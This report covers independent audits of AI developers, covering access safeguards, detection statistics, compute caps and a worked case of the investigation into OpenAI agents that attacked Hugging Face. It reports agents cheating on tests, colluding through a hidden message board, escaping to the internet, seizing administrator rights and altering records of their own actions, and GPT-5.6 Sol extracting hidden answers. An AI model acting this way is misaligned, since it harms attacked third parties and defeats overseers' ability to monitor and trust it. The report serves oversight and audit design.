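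An auditor who is checking internal use doesn't need most customers' conversations, so the company can leave them out. Some will remain, for instance where an employee asked an agent to look into a customer's complaint, but software can mask the names. A company that runs the masking software could also mask evidence, by accident or on purpose. The auditor should therefore be able to test the software on invented records and have someone outside the audited team check a few masked passages.

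Charnock, Williams and colleagues also mention the fear that evaluators on site will uncover misconduct. Like embarrassment, this is no reason to refuse access, but a company can fairly ask for clear rules about what happens if evaluators do find misconduct, including what the auditor must do if a court demands its notes.

### What the safeguards cost the auditor

Some safeguards barely reduce an auditor's independence. These include physical security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check of the auditor's own computer security before work starts. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen logins, and access that nobody remembered to revoke, make nearly every other risk worse. Developers should therefore fix these problems before they restrict what the auditor may see.

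#### Work on the company's premises

When auditors work in the developer's offices, sensitive material can stay in the building. The company can also keep auditors away from unrelated projects and search what they carry out. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect on-site work to make deeper access possible. They're probably right, since a company that would never send its reward records to an outsider might let one read them in a locked room.

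Working on the company's premises gives the auditor less privacy and less control over the evidence. The company knows which room the auditor used and for how long, and can often guess why. If it also decides which notes may leave, it can weaken a report by withholding them, because the auditor will have to write from memory and may be unable to prove months later what a document said. A contract can reduce the problem by letting the auditor keep sealed notes on site that the company may not read or destroy, and by limiting any check of outgoing notes to a list of protected secrets.

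#### Company hardware

A company laptop that can't copy files protects well against leaks, but the company can usually see everything the auditor does on it. The company may learn which tests the auditor favours and train the next model to pass them, or realise that the auditor is close to finding a problem and prepare an explanation.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored company devices, but they also say that developers shouldn't be able to observe the tests. Hurel and colleagues recommend that someone review the record of each session. Monitoring is compatible with private testing only if the people who watch for leaks don't report to the people being audited. For example, the company's security team could receive an alert when someone tries to export a large file, while a third party holds the detailed log and opens it only after a suspected breach.

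A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, may eventually do better because it can run the auditor's tests on the company's model without showing either side the other's secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Enclaves remain slow and awkward for large computations. They also protect tests better than they protect open-ended investigation, in which the auditor has to read the material before knowing what to ask.

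#### Separated teams

An auditor with several clients can assign different people to each developer and bar them from discussing the work. Companies use similar "clean teams" when one considers buying a competitor. Cooling-off periods can stop an evaluator from moving straight to a rival.

Using a separate team for each developer protects trade secrets without restricting the auditor much, but it makes the teams a good deal less skilled, because someone who has seen how two companies monitor their agents will notice faster that a third has left something out. Small auditors may not have enough people to form separate teams. A sensible compromise is to keep technical secrets within each team and let everyone share test methods and general types of failure.

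Dividing access among the auditors on a single audit is riskier. A developer might let one specialist see the security exemptions and another see the network logs, so that neither holds all the sensitive material. But then neither may notice that an agent used an exemption to send out files. At least one senior auditor should be able to see everything that bears on the claim, even if only on the developer's premises.

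#### Queries run by the company's staff

The company can also deny the auditor direct access to its systems. An employee runs the auditor's questions or code and returns the results. This suits customer data and systems that a mistake could damage, but it reduces the auditor's independence more than any other safeguard here. The company sees every question before answering it, and can delay awkward ones, choose which database to search, or edit the results. An auditor who wants to follow an unexpected lead has to ask permission each time, and will probably follow fewer.

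When an employee runs a query for the auditor, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the answer is genuine. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the simulated auditor needed to see inside the model to detect swapped answers. If the query searches records, the auditor can watch the employee run it, keep the exact code and compare the totals with a separate source, such as network logs or the bill for computing time. The auditor can also repeat some queries without warning and plant a few records that a complete search would return.

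These checks catch careless work and crude tampering. They won't stop a developer that controls all the sources and is determined to deceive, so a developer should offer this arrangement only for material it can't protect any other way. The auditor should then state in the report which findings depend on queries the developer ran.

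## How limits on time, compute and staff shape the results

Even an auditor with full access can examine only as much as its time, money and staff allow. If it makes too few test runs, it may miss a rare behaviour. If it cuts the runs short, a model may seem unable to do something it could do in a longer run. Both mistakes can make a model look safer than it is, and readers can't spot them unless the report states the limits.

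### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent of each other. One run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

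n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs, an auditor needs about 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At an assumed $50 a run, that would cost almost $150,000. A $20,000 cap would cover 400 runs and give the auditor about a 33% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 0.33).

If the 400 runs reveal no cases, the auditor can say only that the rate is below about 0.75%, as in the Larkfield example. That is more than seven times the rate it was looking for. (The 3/*n* shortcut used there comes from the same formula, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small.)

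The price of a run varies widely. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the average run cost about $10 when AISI tested models on hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes a test on unsolved maths problems with a limit of $300 per attempt. The table shows what $20,000 buys at each price if the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs.

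| Cost per run | Runs for $20,000 | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if no cases appear | Cost of a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2,000 | 86% | 0.15% | About $30,000 |
| $50 | 400 | 33% | 0.75% | About $150,000 |
| $300 | 66 | 6% | 4.4% | About $900,000 |

With a fixed budget, an auditor must choose between many short runs, which are better for finding rare behaviour, and a few long ones, which are better for finding abilities that take a lot of work to show.

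The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If its reviewers or software notice only 70% of cases, the auditor needs about 4,280 runs instead of 2,995.

### Related runs

Test runs are rarely independent. An auditor might reach 400 runs by giving the model 20 tasks, 20 times each. If the behaviour depends entirely on the task, those 400 runs provide no more information than 20 would, and the upper bound on the behaviour's rate rises from 0.75% to about 14%. If one task in 1,000 triggers the behaviour, the auditor has only a 2% chance of having picked such a task.

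Most cases fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective number of observations, which gives a rough idea here too:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how alike the runs on one task are, from 0 (no more alike than runs on different tasks) to 1 (identical). With 20 runs per task and a ρ of only 0.2, 400 runs carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

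An auditor looking for rare behaviour should therefore usually spend its money on more tasks instead of more repeats, and vary the tools, instructions and length of the tasks. A few repeats are still useful for estimating ρ. But extra runs of the same tests won't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only under conditions none of them reproduce, such as a real connection to the internet.

### A spending cap on unsolved maths problems

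Epoch AI's test shows how limits on spending and time can hide a model's ability. It consists of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

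Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The three additional solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the cap.

One of these solutions came from the original benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half Astra's. Astra could therefore spend more than they intended, and it spent $405 disproving a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. They corrected the costs afterwards and didn't count the solution. With a cap of $405, the official score would have been three. Astra could also see the wrong balance while it worked, and it might have paced itself differently with the correct, lower one.

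The further attempts don't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget, because Epoch AI changed the budget, the number of attempts and the set-up together. Luck probably also played a part, since Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one of three attempts. The extra money had no visible effect on most problems, as Astra made 172 attempts at 56 others and solved none. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

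A problem left unsolved under the cap could still be solvable. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, but this doesn't show what the tested version of Astra could have done with a larger budget.

Astra's results also show that the outcomes of repeated runs on the same problem can be closely correlated. It solved one problem in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four. On the 61 problems it tried at least twice, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, all on the same five problems. Treating the attempts as independent would give Astra about a 7% chance of success on each, which is far too low for a few problems and probably too high for most of the rest.

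### How scores rise with the token budget

AISI has studied the effect of budgets more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the models' scores rose on average between the usual budget (or the top of the usual range) and the larger one.

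| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
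| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results varied widely between the models in the two large averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks were small partly because the budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, so a small cap there left almost no capability unmeasured.

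Hacking tasks are more worrying because scores keep rising as models are given more tokens. Models solved another 8% or so of UK AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on longer simulated attacks, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

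A cap on tokens cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. The cap therefore strongly affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate on hacking tasks, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a cap that was harmless two years ago may now make a model look much less capable than it is.

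Auditors can have good reasons to keep a low token cap. UK AISI set a cap of 2.5 million tokens because without it the models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate time horizons. The cap also let it compare models on equal terms. A low cap is fine for ranking models, but an auditor shouldn't use the resulting score as an estimate of the most a model can do.

A generous test can exaggerate ability too. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the test software told the models whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback may be realistic for hackers, who often know at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a model how to grow a virus gets no such signal from a computer.

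McFadyen and colleagues have a simple test for whether a score has levelled off. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a tenfold increase:

remaining growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, its score is growing by about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens (3 / log₁₀ 2). Anything below 1 point is treated as weak growth. An auditor with only 40 runs can't apply that threshold strictly, because a single extra success adds 2.5 points. A flat curve can also come from a limit on the number of steps or from a poor set-up, so it doesn't prove that the model has reached its own limit.

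### Excluding runs

Auditors also have to decide which runs count. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

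| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times the lowest. The standard method puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the most generous method implies that it can complete tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

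Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a flaw. The model may also be able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats a trick that worked in the test as the skill the task was meant to measure. When METR excluded such runs, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

How an auditor counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose that in ten runs of a long task, a model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats seven times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 67% if the auditor excludes the runs with cheating, which leaves only three runs.

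METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a reasonable fallback, but it made an important conclusion depend partly on the developer's own figures.

Dropping runs that crash or time out can also skew the results. Hard tasks often take longer, and longer runs have more chances to crash, so an auditor who drops the crashed runs may lose mostly hard tasks. It's safer to set the exclusion rules before seeing any results, rerun crashed attempts where possible, and publish the results with and without the excluded runs. An audit of whether a model cheats has to include the runs in which it cheated.

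### Short testing windows

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been giving outside groups and its own staff just days to test its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the days allowed for o3 with the six months allowed for GPT-4.

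Testing conditions improved with GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before its release in August 2025. METR's Beth Barnes said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation. It isn't clear from her comment how much of the improvement came from the extra time. METR also may not get four weeks with the next model.

The number of runs an auditor can fit into a window depends on how many it can make at once:

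runs = hours available × runs at once / hours per run

Astra's two solutions in the Erdős benchmark took 15 and 16 hours. If an auditor can make 20 runs of 16 hours at once, it can complete 150 runs in five days, which gives it a 14% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. In four weeks it can complete 840 runs, which raises the chance to 57%. If the auditor needs three days to get its tests working, a five-day audit leaves time for only 60 runs and a 6% chance, while a four-week audit leaves time for 750 runs.

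A developer can limit an audit through its rate limits as well as through the number of days it allows. Raising a limit of 20 simultaneous runs to 40 would double the number of runs, but it wouldn't give the auditor more time to read them or follow up on surprising results. METR and Redwood Research had about $400,000 of model use for their investigation at OpenAI, but only six days.

A short audit window matters less when the auditor finds a problem. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. Had it found nothing in that time, it would have learned little about whether an attacker who spent longer could succeed.

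### Too few auditors

After Anthropic gave six METR researchers access like an employee's, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in October, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. He still prefers six researchers to none, but wants the number to grow as models become more capable.

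The share of the relevant material that auditors can read is a more useful measure than the number of employees per auditor. If a developer had 3,000 employees, six auditors would mean one for every 500. That ratio understates the auditors' workload, because AI agents produce many of the records and a company can add agents much faster than people.

If six auditors each read 50 transcripts a day for 20 working days, they will read 6,000 in total. If the company has a million transcripts, a random sample of that size will probably miss a rare behaviour. Software can search the whole million, but if it flags 2% of them, the auditors will have time to read fewer than a third of the 20,000 flagged transcripts. They can set the software to flag fewer transcripts, but they will then miss more real cases.

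A small team can still prove a claim false. In three weeks, one METR researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Six people may also be enough to check a narrow claim, such as whether a company's safety team approved every release this year, but they can't support a general claim that the company's internal use of AI is safe.

Limited resources can also change the kind of evidence an auditor collects. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its tests. But a reviewer who doesn't run the experiment can easily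 miss an error in the code or an attack the company never tried.

### How to set and report a cap

The auditor should work out the budget it needs from the claim, before it agrees to a budget from the company.

1. **Decide what the audit must be able to detect.** For a claim about behaviour, this is the highest rate that people could accept. At Larkfield's 50,000 tasks a day, one case in 1,000 would mean 50 a day, so the auditor may need to look for something much rarer. For a claim about ability, the auditor should decide who might misuse the model and how much they could spend. Under the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that risk assessments should consider the computing resources that will foreseeably be available when the model is in use.

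2. **Calculate the budget.** For rare behaviour, divide 3 by the rate to get the approximate number of independent runs, then add more for related runs and cases that reviewers may miss. For ability, raise the budget on a sample of tasks until the score levels off or reaches what the likely attacker could afford. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in a similar way, by checking when extra compute stops bringing harder tasks within a model's reach. The auditor should also count the days and staff it needs to read the results.

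3. **Compare this with the company's offer.** If the offer is too small, the auditor can ask for more, narrow the claim or turn down the work. It shouldn't keep the original claim and hope that fewer runs will do.

4. **Record every limit.** AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time. An audit report should also give the number of attempts per task, the number of simultaneous runs, the feedback the model received, whether it knew its budget, and how many people read the results. It should say who set each limit and how many runs ended because of it.

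5. **Report what the limits left undetectable.** This belongs beside the main result. For the $20,000 example, with a different task in each run, the auditor could write: "We saw no unapproved transfers in 400 runs. The company's spending cap set that number. We had only a 33% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and we can't rule out a rate as high as about 0.75%."

For a test of ability, auditors might write, "The model solved 12 of 40 tasks within 10 million tokens. It solved two of these after the first 5 million, and 20 of the failed runs ended only because they reached the limit. The model might solve more with a higher limit."

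## A worked case: the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible to complete as intended. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat on the test. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

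On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. Their report, published on 26 August, describes the limits of their work in unusual detail, so readers can see how many of those limits affected the findings.

### The terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the following terms:

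- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator rights over one of its internal systems on the first date, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on the second.
- The team would answer seven questions, and everything else was out of scope.
- The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited it back twice, so it spent six days there over three visits.
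- METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.
- OpenAI supplied transcripts with raw chains of thought, and the team could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.
- The team could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
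- The team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report.

Six of the questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

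The answer to the seventh question was yes. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat. This finding is useful to anyone who runs such tests. The team could attribute part of the behaviour to the test, but it couldn't attribute any to how OpenAI had trained the agents, because training was out of scope.

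In practice, the investigation covered a shorter period than agreed. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The team saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system the agents had been using and erased the messages on it. OpenAI attested that nothing critical to the incident was missing from the days in between. The team therefore relied mostly on OpenAI's word for the first eleven days of the period.

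### What the scope left out

Most of the seven questions were about the agents, while most of the excluded questions were about OpenAI. The table lists the exclusions and the evidence an auditor would probably have needed to examine each one.

| Exclusion | Question left unanswered | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Origins in training | Did OpenAI's training reward agents for cheating or for contacting each other? | Reward records, earlier checkpoints, the main model |
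| Earlier message boards, in use since May | When did the behaviour start, and why did it continue? | Transcripts of training runs from May and June |
| Compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | How much control did OpenAI lose, and for how long? | Transcripts and system logs from 14 July onwards |
| Safeguards | Why did OpenAI's protections fail to stop the attack? | Monitoring alerts, staff responses, tests with the filters on |
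| OpenAI's investigation and remediation | Did OpenAI find the whole problem, and will its fixes work? | The plans, internal messages, tests of the fixes |
| A broader pattern | Have OpenAI's agents done similar things elsewhere? | A search of transcripts from other projects |
| Worse behaviour in other circumstances | How far would these agents have gone? | The main model, run in new situations |

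There were already signs that training played a part. According to OpenAI's own report on the incident, quoted by Forlini, unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". One researcher pointed out to the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they followed each other's requests. The investigators couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope.

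The excluded events of May and June also matter for judging OpenAI's fixes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice the agents' secret forum for weeks. Staff cleaned up the affected system after discovering that agents had reached the internet, but the agents got out again two days later without anyone noticing. Since one clean-up had already failed, there was a good case for letting outsiders examine the next one.

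OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the test. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

The question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern soon became more pressing. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of other cases like the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), one of the members says OpenAI refused to answer. In September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a hijacked German wiki.

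Three people couldn't have answered all these questions in six days, so even a good scope would have left some of them out. But OpenAI covered several of the excluded subjects in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check, so the public had only the company's account of those subjects.

### How the findings changed with more data

The team's conclusions changed a great deal between the first visit and the last.

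| Visit | Evidence | What the team could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; part of the message board, then the full copy late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | The main types of message and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
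| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The order of events, the large joint projects and who coordinated them, and the fact that agents had altered some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. During its second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board to find out how much was missing. Fifteen of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

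Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, so OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The team had therefore been trying to explain the attack without about 70% of the relevant activity.

The team used the larger set of transcripts to correct at least one important misunderstanding. It had assumed that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project. During the third visit it learned that the word was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that coordinated much of the cheating and sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. A report based on the first two visits could have missed one of the main organisers.

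The team also learned only on the third visit that agents had altered some of the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such changes. An earlier search for deception had missed them.

The investigators had no right to the extra data. On 3 August they asked OpenAI for a fuller set, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI at first accepted the offer because it expected the fuller set to take substantial time to assemble, but changed its mind after its own check confirmed how much was missing. The investigators would otherwise have reported that they had seen only a minority of the activity, which may have given OpenAI a reason to provide more. An auditor in a similar position can measure what is missing and put the figure in the draft, even without a contractual right to widen the scope.

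### Checking that the records were complete

For the last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple rule that the investigators could understand. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July and found 1,196 that referred to the main message board, 1,074 from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the 1,196 were already among the first 285.

The team then drew another 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one.

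| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Probably found the agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That is a reasonable best estimate, but a sample of 100 can't quite guarantee it. With one miss in 100, agents missing from the dataset could account for up to about 5% of the activity, at 95% confidence. If all six probable matches were wrong, they could account for up to about 13%.

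The transcripts also had gaps, partly because some agents' working environments had reset and lost recent activity. Allowing for these gaps, the team estimates that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This check could only reveal missing agents that had posted on the main board. Agents also communicated in other places, and an agent that never used the main board would have appeared in neither the sample nor the new transcripts. The team's searches suggested that the other channels carried little of the traffic. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the system that hosted it. This fitted the team's understanding, but the team didn't examine the figure carefully.

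It is harder to be sure that nobody had changed the records. Agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, though they can't rule it out. The altered transcripts they found contained small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed more skilful changes.

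The team also had to reconstruct when things happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. It looked for places where an agent's transcript showed the current time, and estimated the times of the actions in between. It tested this method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The tests mostly covered stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. The sequence of events over several days is therefore fairly reliable, but the order of two actions a minute apart may not be.

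### Analysis by AI agents

Three people couldn't read the transcripts themselves. At a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read, and many were several times longer. The team gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified behaviour and selected passages for people to check.

These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Checking the agents' work was difficult because they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

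The analysis also tended to be too charitable. In one case, an agent taking part in the attack had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The agent that analysed the transcript did not clearly call this deceptive. When the team asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too concerning.

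GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. A second analysis with a different developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the team could have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers.

More computing power could not make up for the shortage of people. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, and the team ran twelve searches for different kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts. The team had no time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of these searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks.

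As a result, some findings are more reliable than others. The number of messages comes mainly from counting entries on the board, so it should be roughly right. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker still, because it holds only if the model recognised deception, reported it honestly and missed few cases. The same is true of the finding that agents considered alerting a human in only three to six cases and never did. The team warns that its searches could have missed stronger examples of deception.

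### What OpenAI allowed the team to publish

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the parts whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out at least one passage because even a paraphrase would have sounded more certain than they were.

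Competitors can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, so OpenAI had a reason to limit how much of it was quoted, but another 70 short excerpts would probably have taught them very little. The limit matters to readers because the agents' reasoning is terse and often ambiguous, and the team's conclusions about the agents' motives depend on how it interpreted particular phrases. Readers can't check those interpretations from a paraphrase.

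The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. This is more informative than silence, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to make the team publish the statement if it were false. But it covers only what the investigators considered important to their conclusions, which concern only the seven questions. The statement could therefore be true even if OpenAI had removed a fact about its monitoring that was important to the public.

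Some of the redactions that the text does note are significant. For example, OpenAI removed context about how it had trained and used the main model. The origins of the behaviour were already out of scope, so readers learned very little about the most likely place to look for a cause.

OpenAI responded to drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. Apart from redactions, it commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the team made some changes in response. In a footnote, the investigators admit that, as with the Frontier Risk Report, they considered METR's relationship with the company. They also worried that being too hard on OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say that both considerations affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but that they stand by their conclusions.

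The second concern is more about the public interest than METR's own, but it could bias a report in the same direction. Although readers can't tell which sentences the team softened, they can allow for the possibility because the investigators disclosed it.

### The critics' case

Critics mostly fault OpenAI and the lack of any law, and many praise the investigators' work. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, has the staff to examine the systems involved, and can work with outside experts such as METR.

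The proposed model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. An airline can't tell the NTSB to ignore the aircraft's maintenance or anything that happened after the crash. Airlines and manufacturers help with investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB leads the investigation and decides the conclusions. In the investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, the company set the dates to be covered, could veto questions, selected the data and could remove facts from the report.

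Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects the argument that trade secrets make deep access impossible. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which a coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the federal government to open its own investigation with the support of independent auditors.

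Other critics object that the team was too small and that it had to analyse the attack with a model that had taken part in it. Some don't consider the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decides whether to invite the same people again.

### The investigators' reply

Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, and that their investigation "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI was still investigating the attack itself when they arrived. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, answered their questions, and let them return when they found their evidence was incomplete.

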